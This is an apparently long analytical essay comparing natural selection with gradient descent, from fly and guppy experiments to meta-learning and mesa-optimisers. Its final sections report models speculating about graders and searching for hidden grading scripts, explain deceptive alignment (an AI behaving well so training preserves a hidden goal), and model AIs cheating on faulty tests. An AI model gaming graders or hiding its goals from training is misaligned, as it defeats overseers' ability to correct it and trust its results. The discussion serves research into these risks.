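Berke and colleagues' result depends on each agent using one fixed perceptual map for every task. If places instead looked "good" to the forager in the example because of their food when it was hungry and because of their water when it was thirsty, it would average about 4.6 in both conditions and never need a generally accurate percept. Berke and colleagues think human perception doesn't change with our goals in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for instance, two equal lines still look unequal after someone has measured them. They acknowledge that this view is controversial and present their conclusion as conditional on it.

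An animal with enough separate senses could also avoid the conflict by devoting one to food and another to water. The pressure towards accuracy exists only while the animal has more tasks than dimensions it can perceive.

Other features of the simulations were unfavourable to accuracy. Berke and colleagues excluded payoff functions that only rise or only fall, for which a map tuned to payoffs is automatically accurate. Almost all the starting maps were inaccurate, and most mutations produced inaccurate maps. They also assumed that all maps were equally easy for a nervous system to produce, although a single boundary between two colours may be easier than several.

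The test for accuracy is weak, though, since a forager that sees the whole slope as either "drier" or "wetter" passes it. The researchers had put the resources in the order that perception could preserve, and nearby resources had similar payoffs. The simulations can't show whether the space and time we perceive resemble anything real, so Berke and colleagues go too far when they conclude that humans perceive the world as it is. An accurate percept also isn't a world model, because it doesn't predict what any action will do.

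The more modest conclusion is that an animal with several conflicting needs benefits from perceiving features of the world that matter to all of them. This agrees with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which an agent needs a world model only if it pursues varied goals. Hoffman's theory could still hold for simpler animals. Berke and colleagues suggest that a dung beetle may have only one use for its ball of dung, in which case perceiving only the ball's payoff could be enough.

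## Experiments and comparative studies on animals

Researchers who breed animals can choose which ones leave offspring, but unlike researchers who write simulations, they can't choose how the animals vary. Breeding experiments can therefore show whether selection improves learning in real nervous systems, and what the animals lose in exchange.

### Flies that had to remember a bitter taste

In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) let caged flies lay eggs on two jellies, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the jellies also contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies can taste but not smell. The researchers then replaced both jellies with fresh ones without quinine, and did so again three hours later. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the flavor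 that had not been bitter. They alternated the bitter flavor between generations, so no inherited preference for one fruit could help in every generation. Eight populations of 150 flies went through this procedure, and eight control populations went through it without quinine.

At first the flies showed no sign of remembering which jelly had been bitter. From about generation 15, the selected flies consistently laid more of their eggs on the right jelly than the controls did. Mery and Kawecki estimated that by generation 23, better learning gave the selected flies a 15% fitness advantage under these conditions.

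The controls could also learn, but more slowly. The selected flies changed where they laid their eggs after one 45-minute session with a bitter jelly, while the controls needed 135 to 225 minutes. Given enough training, both reached the same level. The controls had lost the association two hours later, but the selected flies still had it after three hours. Selection therefore made learning faster and memory longer in flies that could already learn. Like Kozielska and Weissing's simulation, the experiment does not show how learning first evolves.

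Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, reports that the selected flies, which had improved at learning about fruit juice, also became better at avoiding an odour that had come before violent shaking, and remembered it better a day later. This gives some support to the idea that selection on particular problems can produce an ability that works on others, though these two problems are rather similar, since both require a fly to connect a smell or flavour with something unpleasant. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, mentions unpublished results in which the same flies learned better about sugar, which would widen the range of problems a little.

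In Stephens's account, learning shouldn't improve if the same jelly is best in every generation, but it did improve when Mery tested this. He always bred some populations from eggs laid on orange jelly and others from eggs laid on pineapple. In half of the populations of each kind, the flies first encountered the wrong jelly with quinine in it, so they could learn to avoid it. These populations evolved better learning, even though an inherited preference would have served them just as well. Perhaps learning was useful while the inherited preference was still weak. In a much longer experiment, instinct might have taken over, as it largely did in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

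The same experiment also tested the Baldwin effect, with mixed results. When selected to prefer pineapple, flies that could learn evolved a stronger inborn preference than flies that couldn't, but when selected to prefer orange, they evolved a weaker one.

Kawecki's explanation depends on the flies' initial preference. Before selection, they laid about 57% of their eggs on orange. He suggests that learning changes behaviour most in flies without a strong preference, because flies that strongly prefer the wrong jelly rarely sample the other one, and flies that strongly prefer the right one have little to learn. If learning raises one fly's use of the right jelly from 30% to 35% and another's from 40% to 55%, the gap between them doubles, so selection on the inborn preference strengthens. If it raises one fly's use from 60% to 75% and another's from 70% to 80%, the gap halves and selection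 weakens. Kawecki presents this as a hypothesis, and other explanations are possible.

### What the better learners lost

In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki put ten eggs from a selected or control population in a vial with ten eggs from a white-eyed strain, where the larvae competed for food. When food was plentiful, selected and control larvae did equally well. When it was very scarce, control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, and selected flies only about 55% in theirs. The selected flies were at this disadvantage as larvae, before they had learned anything about where to lay eggs.

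These percentages mean that four control flies survived for every white-eyed fly, compared with only 1.2 selected flies. A control larva was therefore about three times as successful as a selected one when food was short. In the selection experiment, the researchers raised the larvae at low density, so this weakness hardly mattered. If the selected flies had their 15% advantage in every generation, food shortages this severe in more than about one generation in eight would cancel it. This rough calculation combines two separate experiments, but it suggests how flies could have the genes for better learning and still not evolve it in the wild.

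Using the ability to learn can also reduce the number of eggs flies lay. Mery trained flies every day for 24 days, switching which jelly was bitter each day, and compared them with flies from the same populations that had nothing to learn. In the populations not selected for learning, training did not affect the number of eggs laid. In the selected populations, the trained flies laid progressively fewer eggs than the untrained ones. By the end, the selected populations that still learned best had the largest reductions in egg laying, with a correlation of −0.93. However, this correlation comes from only five populations, and some of them showed no clear reduction.

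Kawecki also reports a trade-off with ageing, in which selected females lived 15% shorter lives than controls and selected males 10% shorter. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found the reverse effect, with flies that had evolved long lives learning almost 40% less well when young. Flies that had adapted to very poor food as larvae also became worse learners. Wild flies rarely grow old, so Kawecki thinks the losses in larval competition matter more than those in lifespan.

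Faster learning has had smaller drawbacks in other animals. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitoid wasps that researchers selected for fast learning. These wasps lived as long as the controls and had as many offspring. When selection stopped, however, their learning slowly returned to its old level, which suggests a small disadvantage that did not show up in the other measurements.

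Most animals are only moderate learners, and *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists three possible reasons. Selection may not favour better learning, the population may lack the right kind of genetic variation, or the drawbacks of better learning may outweigh its benefits. The flies' rapid response to selection makes the second reason unlikely, at least for Mery and Kawecki's task. This supports step 4 of the argument, because selection could easily produce better learning, but it weakens step 3.

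### When experience is worth following

Mery and Kawecki alternated which jelly was good, but didn't vary how reliable experience was. In an experiment on fruit flies, Dunlap-Lehtilä varied both the fixity of the best action, which is how often the same choice is best, and the reliability of experience, which is how often what an animal has just experienced points to the best choice.

A simple calculation shows how they should interact. Suppose orange is the better jelly in a fraction *f* of generations, where *f* is more than half, and a fly's experience points to the better jelly with probability *r*. If experience favours orange, a fly should choose orange whether or not it learns. The difference arises only when experience favours pineapple. This happens either because orange is better and the experience is misleading, with probability *f*(1 − *r*), or because pineapple is better and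 the experience is correct, with probability (1 − *f*)*r*. Following experience is the better policy if

(1 − *f*)*r* > *f*(1 − *r*)

which simplifies to *r* > *f*. If orange is better in 80% of generations, a fly should ignore experience that is right 70% of the time and follow experience that is right 90% of the time. Any cost of learning raises the bar.

Dunlap-Lehtilä ran the selection for 30 generations and found that the combination of fixity and reliability determined where learning evolved. The published version, Dunlap and Stephens's *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009), includes both variables. The experiment is a better test of the theory than showing that learning evolves in a changing environment, because the researchers also specified when learning should fail to evolve.

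A second experiment tested which cues flies would evolve to learn about. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) varied the reliability of odours and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies from populations in which odours had been reliable learned better about odours than colours, and flies from populations with reliable colours did the reverse. The researchers had predicted both results. According to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, the laboratory lost its evolved populations during the pandemic, so nobody can study these flies further.

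Biologists call this prepared learning. Rats, for example, easily connect a stomach illness with an earlier taste, but not with an earlier light or sound. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, a theoretical paper from 2025, argues that one set of learning mechanisms can produce such differences if selection adjusts how quickly animals form and lose each kind of association. That would reconcile the two fly experiments. Selection can improve a general mechanism and also bias it towards cues that were informative in the past. But this inherited bias will mislead an animal if it faces a problem that depends on a cue its ancestors could safely ignore.

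Quick learning can also be a disadvantage in the wild. *The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants that were slower to reverse a learned association survived longer after release. The study is correlational, so something else about the slow birds may have protected them. The formula suggests a possible reason. If the world usually stays the same and unexpected outcomes are often due to chance, a bird that abandons a good rule after a few bad experiences will do worse than one that keeps it.

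Some of the selection pressure on learning comes from mates and rivals. In nature, male fruit flies compete for females and choose which ones to court. The New York Times (2014) reported an experiment in which Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki forced flies into monogamy. After a few dozen generations, the males were worse at learning. This slightly supports the argument about hostile surroundings, and shows that selection can let learning decline when fewer tasks require it.

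### Guppies with bigger brains

The biologist Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues selected guppies directly for brain size. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the design. The researchers let three groups of 75 pairs breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. From each group, they founded one line from the offspring of parents with large brains for their body length and another from the offspring of parents with small ones.

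After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4%, and the large-brained lines had 11.9% more neurons. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* links the change to the activity of a single gene and notes that such a quick response suggests the variation was already in the population. Selection can therefore produce a slightly larger brain easily, but this is little evidence about larger increases.

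Large-brained female guppies did better at a task in which they used the number of symbols to find food. The large-brained lines also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, as expected if brains compete with other organs for energy. In later work, large-brained guppies survived better alongside predators. Whether a larger brain is beneficial overall therefore depends on how common predators are, because a large-brained guppy with few predators still has fewer offspring but gains little in return.

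Two other biologists, Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, doubted that the experiment showed that bigger brains cause better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, and a second task gave it some support. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males.

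Two other studies complicate those results. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and found no link between brain size and the strategy the fish used. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, found that selection for large brains had also produced more proactive fish. A bolder fish may find the female in a maze sooner because it starts exploring sooner, even if it remembers the route no better. I think the guppy experiments are better evidence that brains require a lot of resources than of what brains are for.

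### Comparing species

Breeding experiments last for dozens of generations at most, so biologists compare species to study evolution over millions of years. The leading idea, the cognitive buffer hypothesis, is that large brains help animals survive variable or unfamiliar conditions by letting them change their behaviour.

People have released birds all over the world, which provides a crude test of whether intelligence helps animals with challenges that nothing prepared them for. House sparrows, for example, were introduced to New Zealand, where none of their ancestors had evolved. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues examined more than 600 such introductions and found that species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. They also linked this success to innovation, such as eating new foods.

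*Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*, however, found no evidence that brain size predicted which parrots would form breeding populations in the United States. The only significant predictor was how long ago people had first introduced the species. Parrots all have fairly large brains, so brain size may vary less among them than among birds in general. The analysis also left out factors such as the number of birds released.

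Invaders can also succeed by other means. *Drosophila subobscura*, a European fruit fly, has spread in Chile. *Introduced Drosophila subobscura populations perform better than native populations* gave native and introduced flies an egg-laying task much like Mery and Kawecki's, with banana and strawberry odours. The introduced flies learned about as well as the native ones but did better because they laid more eggs.

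A large brain can help an animal in one new environment and harm it in another. Captive parrots often develop repetitive behaviours such as biting cage bars or pacing a fixed route. According to *Nature calls*, species with relatively large brains are the most prone to them, and brain size explains over a quarter of the variation between species in behaviours like bar-biting. Monk parakeets are very successful invaders, but they are among the species that do badly in cages. A cage is unlike anything their ancestors faced, but it offers few problems that intelligence could solve.

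In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (2016), Sayol, Maspons and colleagues looked at natural ranges instead of introductions. They combined brain sizes for more than 1,200 species with satellite measurements of how plant productivity changes over time. Species with relatively large brains were more likely to live where conditions varied more.

This could mean that variable places select for large brains, or that large-brained birds were better able to move into variable places. Sayol and colleagues' reconstruction of the birds' history fits the first explanation, but they couldn't rule out the second. In 2017 Trevor Fristoe and colleagues favoured the second, after finding that large brains had often evolved before birds colonised variable habitats. On either account, a large brain is useful in a changing environment. But if large brains came first, something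 other than environmental change must have selected for them, and step 1 of the argument wouldn't explain their origin.

Shared ancestry can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose one large-brained crow species settled in a seasonal region long ago and gave rise to 40 species that still live there. Counting each species separately would give 40 cases in favour of the hypothesis, though there may be only one. Biologists correct for this with statistical methods that use the family tree, but the accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the tree and of the assumed pattern of evolution. They also have to correct for body size, since larger animals generally have larger brains. After this correction, a lineage whose body shrinks faster than its brain will appear to have gained brainpower.

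Brain size is also not a very good measure of intelligence. *Bird brains* reports that the brains of parrots and songbirds contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of similar size. Comparing birds only with other birds avoids the worst of this problem, but two birds with brains of the same size may still differ in how many neurons they have and where.

Many birds have small brains even though they live in variable places all year. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* gives the example of grouse. Like the leaf-eater in the berry example, a grouse can survive the winter on tough food that is always available, such as conifer needles or twigs, if its gut can digest it. The same winter can therefore favour a large brain in one lineage and a large gut in another, depending partly on the traits each starts with.

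### Goals and habits in the same animal

None of this evidence shows whether an animal chooses an action because of the result it expects. A fly that avoids pineapple after a bitter taste may simply dislike the smell, and a bird with a large brain may just have many habits.

Psychologists separate these possibilities with outcome devaluation. In a classic version, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, a rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever and makes the rat ill after it eats the pellets, so it no longer wants them. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever, but pressing it produces nothing. This is essential because if pellets still arrived, the rat could learn from them that pressing has become a bad idea.

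Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed the lever less after learning that the pellets were bad, which suggests that they had been pressing in order to get pellets. A rat that presses for this reason can combine two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are bad. A rat with only a habit should have pressed as much as before, because the sight of the lever triggers pressing and nothing bad had ever happened after a press.

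Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to perform two actions for two different foods and then devalued one food. The rats reduced the action that had produced that food but kept performing the other, so the change can't be explained by illness making them less active in general. They must have had and used information about which action led to which outcome, which is a small world model. The theorems about competent agents could not establish that an agent uses such a model.

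Rats also act from habit. In 1982 Adams found that rats pressed a lever for food less after the food was devalued (made unappealing) if they had earned 100 pellets during training, but not if they had earned 500. Damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, can make a rat's behaviour sensitive to devaluation again after long training, while damage to a neighbouring part can make it insensitive from the start. This suggests that partly separate systems support goal-directed and habitual control, and that a healthy animal can use both. The shift to habit with practice is less reliable in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce it.

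It makes sense for selection to keep both habits and choice by consequences. Choosing by consequences lets an animal react immediately when the value of an outcome changes, but it takes time and depends on accurate predictions, as the planner that ate one worm in its life shows. A habit is quick, and it's good enough while conditions stay the same. An animal that has pressed the same lever 500 times has good reason to expect them to stay the same. So the evidence from rats supports the claim that selection can favour a world model, but counts against the idea that an animal with such a model uses it for every choice.

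It supports step 6 much less. A rat could pass the test with a rule such as "when hungry, do what leads to food, unless the food is disgusting". Like the animal Sterelny described, it would know what its actions lead to without comparing food, warmth and safety on a common scale. To find evidence of such a scale, an experimenter would have to vary amounts, probabilities and kinds of reward together and check whether the rat's choices stay consistent.

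### Living without a brain

Most successful organisms never evolved intelligence. Plants make up most of the mass of living things, and bacteria far outweigh all animals together, yet neither group has neurons. Sponges, which are animals without neurons, have lived in the sea for over 500 million years by filtering food from water.

Nervous systems can become smaller or simpler, both within an animal's lifetime and over evolution. A young sea squirt swims with a simple brain and sense organs until it attaches to a surface. It then breaks down much of its nervous system and spends the rest of its life filtering water. Many parasites have evolved simpler nervous systems than their free-living relatives. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats that lived on Mallorca and Menorca without large predators, had a brain about half the size expected for its body.

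These cases show that selection doesn't always move towards intelligence, but they don't refute the conditional argument, and several of them fit it. A sponge has few actions to choose between, so knowing their consequences would hardly help it. A large brain is less useful to an animal that never moves again, or one with no predators to outwit, but it still uses as much energy. The ancestors of *Myotragus* had already evolved a large brain, so difficulty in evolving one can't explain why its brain was small. The reduction suggests that the benefits of a large brain no longer justified the energy it used.

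In 2023 Jan Bielecki and colleagues reported that even box jellyfish, which have neurons but no central brain, can learn from collisions to judge how far away an obstacle is. Simple learning may therefore be much more widespread than large brains, as we would expect from the argument if learning requires less than a world model does.

However, it's easy to explain each case after the fact. If an animal is clever, its environment must have rewarded cleverness, and if it isn't, the disadvantages must have outweighed the benefits. Because this reasoning fits every organism, it can't be used to predict anything. Dunlap and Stephens avoided this problem by setting the conditions before they let the flies evolve. The comparative studies are weaker on this point. Biologists can measure how seasonal a habitat is before they look at the brains of its birds, but they can't yet predict which lineages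 will evolve larger brains and which will evolve larger guts.

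## Whether gradient descent selects as evolution does

The researchers who bred flies and guppies chose which animals would leave offspring. Gradient descent usually changes a single network a little at a time instead of selecting from a population. The evidence from animals therefore applies to trained networks only if this process favours the same designs as keeping the best of many variants.

### What a gradient step does

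Suppose a network with a single weight, *w*, predicts how sweet a berry is by multiplying its redness by *w*. The weight is 1, the berry's redness is 2 and its true sweetness is 6. The network predicts 2, so its squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error at this point, which is −16 for each unit of *w*. Training moves the weight down the slope:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

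With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises from 1 to 1.8, and the squared error for this berry falls to 5.76. A large network has billions of weights, and training calculates the slopes for all of them at once.

Natural selection could make the same change by trial. If two offspring had weights of 0.9 and 1.1, the second would predict better and leave more descendants. Gradient descent therefore selects among the close neighbours of the current network, but without building and testing them. It is also much more efficient. In a network with a million weights, a small random mutation typically changes the error by about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same size, and half of such mutations increase the error.

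Gradient descent, like evolution, has difficulty finding designs that are useless until they are nearly complete. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that both are local searches, which may never find a good design if worse ones surround it. Hinton and Nowlan's all-or-nothing task, for example, would give gradient descent no slope to follow.

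Reinforcement learning looks more like natural selection because it depends on random variation. Training raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than usual, so it can't reinforce an action that the agent never tries. An action with a one in a million chance of occurring in each attempt has only about a 10% chance of occurring in the first 100,000 attempts.

### Where the two processes differ

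| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What it alters | DNA, which shapes the brain indirectly | The network's weights themselves |
| How often feedback comes | Through survival and offspring, over a lifetime | After each batch of examples or attempts |
| What the next version inherits | Genes, but not what the parent's brain learned | All the weights, including everything training has put there |
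| Which challenges it covers | Whatever the lineage meets, including rivals that evolve | Whatever the developers include in training |

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold about 6 billion bits. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't list them individually. Hubinger and colleagues call this limit an information funnel. It favours compact instructions, such as a rule for learning or for searching through possible plans, over a long list of responses. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, without this funnel, so a network can store a far longer list of responses.

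The difference in inheritance also weakens the argument that training selects for the ability to learn. A rat's knowledge of its burrow dies with it, so every generation needs to be able to learn. A network, however, carries what it has learned from one training step to the next. Training may therefore be more like a single animal's lifetime of practice than like evolution, and long practice can produce habits. If training is more like evolution, the equivalent of lifetime learning is whatever the network picks up during a task while its weights stay fixed.

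Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, emphasise that gradient descent follows an error signal towards an objective, while evolution only requires organisms to survive long enough to reproduce. Many designs can meet that requirement, and organisms can avoid competition by finding new niches. On this account, evolution should produce more variety than gradient descent but get less close to the best solution to any one problem. But the requirement is easy to meet only where competition is weak, because lineages with more surviving offspring displace others in the same niche.

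### When the best network is one that learns

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the strongest reason to expect gradient descent to produce learners. The paper describes a network with a memory, trained on many tasks. At the start of each round, the memory is reset to the same initial state, and the training program picks a task at random without revealing it to the network. The network makes predictions as it observes the results, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Because the weights and the initial memory are the same for every task, the network can adapt to a task only by using what it observes.

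Suppose each task is a coin with its own probability of heads, and all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The network forecasts every flip. Its loss in nats is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the side that came up. Across all the coins, heads and tails are equally common, so the best fixed forecast is 0.5, which has an average loss of 0.693 nats per flip. A forecaster that used each coin's true probability of heads would average 0.5 nats.

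The best forecaster that doesn't know the bias gives heads a probability of

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

Its average cost falls as it sees more flips.

| Flips already seen | Average cost of the next forecast, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.637 |
| 3 | 0.587 |
| 10 | 0.539 |
| 100 | 0.505 |

After three heads in three flips, it forecasts heads with a probability of 4/5. A forecast of 1 would bring an infinite loss if the next flip were tails.

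Gradient descent can find this rule without anyone programming Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. On average, 25 of every 100 coins in training start with three heads, and 20 of those come up heads again. A network that minimises its loss after three heads must therefore forecast a 0.8 probability of heads. The same holds for every other history, because the flips that follow it in the training data already have the frequencies Bayes' rule predicts.

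Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of ten coin flips and examined its memory. The memory states formed a pattern that closely resembled the one the theory predicts, in which heads then tails leads to the same state as tails then heads. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues later found that such networks closely matched ideal Bayesian agents on several prediction and gambling tasks (*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, 2020).

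A network that acts can benefit in the same way. If training maximises the network's average reward over tasks it can't identify in advance, the best policy takes actions that maximise expected reward given what it has observed so far, and explores when the information is likely to gain more reward than exploring gives up. This is the best support that gradient descent offers for step 6. In one respect it is better than evolution's support, because training normally adds up rewards across tasks, while the losses from a bad winter multiply through the generations. The extra penalty on shared risk in Robson's lineages therefore disappears. Ortega and colleagues note that minimising average loss ignores how much the loss varies, which they consider a weakness when a system's model of the world may be wrong.

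### What the coin learner can't do

The result describes the best possible network, and Ortega and colleagues say it is a very strong assumption that training finds that network. Coin flips are an easy case because the forecast for the next flip after ten flips depends only on the number of heads so far. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips but only 11 possible numbers of heads, so the network needs only 11 memory states. If every sequence called for a different forecast, the number of states needed would double with each flip.

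The tasks must also be hard to identify in advance. If each coin had its bias stamped on it, a network could read the stamp and make a good forecast without learning anything from the flips. The learner can also use only the kinds of pattern that its training made useful, so learning how to learn about biased coins doesn't give it a general ability to learn. Given a coin that alternates between heads and tails, it would keep forecasting close to 0.5, because the order of the flips never mattered in training.

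Ortega and colleagues argue that a network with limited memory can start to learn this way from one long stream of data, even if developers don't divide training into separate tasks. The network keeps returning to the same memory state while the process that produces the data is in different hidden states, so each return is like the start of a new task. Developers then have little control over what kind of learner they get.

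*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) applies the theory to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The guarantee holds only if the network can represent the ideal predictor and training fully converges. Even so, predicting text resembles predicting coins in that the model has to infer from the start of a document what kind of document it is and who might have written it.

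### When training produces an internal optimiser

The coin learner only counts. It doesn't compare possible actions or have a goal. Hubinger and colleagues reserve "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer optimised it to, but it doesn't optimise anything itself. A network can likewise do well in training without any internal search.

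They expect varied environments to favour internal search, and they illustrate why with a simple model. Training has a total of *P* bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the number of candidate policies. It can spend them on tuning responses to particular situations or on building a search procedure. A procedure that supplies *x* bits of optimisation whenever the network runs costs *f*(*x*) bits to build. If there are *N* situations and each needs a completely different response, training chooses *x* to maximise

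(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

The tuning is divided among all the situations, while the search works on the one the network faces. Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is 10*x*².

| Number of situations | Share of training spent on building search | Optimisation per situation, in bits | The same without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025% | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 102.5 | 100 |
| 400 | 40% | 35 | 25 |
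| 1,000 | 100% | 31.6 | 10 |

With ten situations, search is hardly worth building. With 1,000, training should spend everything on it.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its assumption that each situation needs a completely different response favours search. Real situations overlap. For example, a habit of avoiding snakes works in every forest, so training doesn't have to instil it separately for each one. The model in effect compares search with memorised answers, although the stronger alternative to search is a set of heuristics that each work in many situations.

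Other features of training affect whether a network learns to search. A preference for short descriptions favours search, because a program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of turns through one long maze. A limit on running time favours heuristics, which run quickly because they are worked out in advance. Memory helps search by letting the network store intermediate results and continue from them. Developers can also reduce the need for learned search by programming search into the system, as they did with the best chess and Go programs of 2019.

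Training a network to predict people might also produce an optimiser. Human behaviour results partly from planning, so a network that predicts it well may acquire an ability to plan that it can also use for other purposes. This is a hypothesis, and experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks plan at all.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect the optimiser's objective to be a proxy, similar to the reason animals need tastes in Samuelson and Swinkels's account. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to infer that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Training can spare an agent such inferences by giving it useful proxies from the start.

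This argument may be weaker for AI than for animals. Early humans couldn't observe DNA, so they would have needed an inborn model of it to aim at spreading their genes. A language model has already learned about training, graders and reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it could represent its selection criterion much more easily.

### Why training may stop at heuristics

Narrow training tasks favour nothing beyond heuristics. A few rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so more training on that game adds no pressure towards planning. The developers' choice of tasks takes the place of the ecological conditions in step 1 of the argument.

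*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* describes how planning could nevertheless grow out of heuristics as tasks become more varied. Its example is a network that plays platform games. The network starts with fixed reactions, such as jumping when something flies at it. If jump height varies between levels, it learns to test its jump and adjust its reactions. If abilities also combine, so that jumping sometimes fires a weapon, it soon faces too many combinations to store. Twenty abilities form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more. The network then does better if it can work out new reactions from a goal, and better still if it can test them in a world model before acting. Planning becomes useful in more situations until it controls the whole system.

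The essay presents this story as speculation that is surely wrong in its details. The story does show that each stage could be useful in itself, as step 4 requires. But the network keeps advancing only because the story keeps adding new kinds of variation. If jump height were the last thing to vary, the network would stop advancing once it could handle that. Planning also does not always do better once it appears, as Singh and colleagues' worm-eater with a faulty model showed.

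Pretraining poses a different problem for the argument. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of which people wrote while pursuing goals. The text contains their plans, explanations and corrected mistakes, so a model can imitate competent behaviour instead of having to develop it from scratch. Animals and language models are therefore not independent cases of selection producing agents. Treating them as independent may count some of the evidence twice, as would treating 40 species of crow descended from one ancestor as 40 separate cases.

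How much this matters depends on what reinforcement learning adds after pretraining, and researchers disagree about that, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models. Some find that reinforcement learning makes good answers more frequent without creating new ways of reasoning. For example, a model might solve a problem in 2% of attempts before this training and 90% afterwards, but the original model already had an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Even weak or random rewards can improve performance in mathematics, apparently by bringing out methods the model already had. Other researchers report that long enough training, with periodic resets, produces strategies that the original model lacked.

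If the first group is right, reinforcement learning mostly selects among designs that came from human text. This would solve the problem of reaching agency in step 4, but it would be little evidence about whether training could produce agency from a random network.

### Reward as a cause and as a goal

Even a network that becomes an agent need not pursue reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, without necessarily making the agent want reward. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and move it. Training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot already has them and they influence what it does.

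Turner doesn't accept that selecting for high reward must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success and produced animals that want other things. If a robot gets reward exactly when rubbish reaches the bin, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for binning rubbish. If every bin is also red, it selects just as strongly for bringing rubbish to red objects.

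Some reinforcement learning methods provably converge on the policy with the most reward if the agent explores thoroughly. A person who tried every addictive drug many times would probably become addicted. Most people foresee this and don't try them, and an agent that cares about clean floors could avoid taking control of its own reward for the same reason.

Turner limits the argument to model-free methods, in which the agent doesn't plan with an explicit model. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. Turner has also since accepted that pretraining weakens one of his original arguments. He had assumed that an agent would develop other motivations before it could think about reward, but a language model already has a concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts.

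There is now some evidence of reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their answers accordingly. Versions of OpenAI's o3 targeted the grading mechanism, for example by looking for hidden grading scripts, in up to a third of samples on tests designed to reveal this behaviour.

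These observations don't settle what the models want. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two things that people often conflate. One is training that reinforces bad behaviour because the reward function scores it highly, and the other is a model cheating on the task in front of it. A model that cheats might want reward, or it might have learned to be so persistent that it tries anything that could pass the test. Cheating alone therefore doesn't refute Turner's claim, which is about whether models want reward. It does show that training an agent on a task doesn't guarantee that it will want what the developers had in mind.

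### Which motivations survive training

In December 2025 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a behavioural selection model for predicting AI motivations. In such a model, a motivation survives if it causes behaviour that leads training to preserve or strengthen it. Reward-seeking is one of several motivations that could survive this way.

Suppose developers train an AI to write software and reward it when automatic tests pass. The AI might want the tests to pass, or it might want the software to work. It might have an unrelated long-term goal and write good software so that training won't change that goal, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Or it might have only a collection of habits that produce good code. If software passes the tests exactly when it works, all four kinds of AI earn the same reward, and selection on behaviour can't distinguish them.

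Suppose that 5% of the tests are faulty and can be passed only by cheating. An AI that wants the tests to pass succeeds every time, while one that insists on working software succeeds 95% of the time. If these were competing types whose shares grew in proportion to reward, the first would rise from 0.1% to half of the population in about 135 rounds. But the deceptive AI would cheat too, and the AI with a collection of habits could learn another one for faulty tests. So the faulty tests select against insisting on working software, but they don't determine which of the other motivations replaces it.

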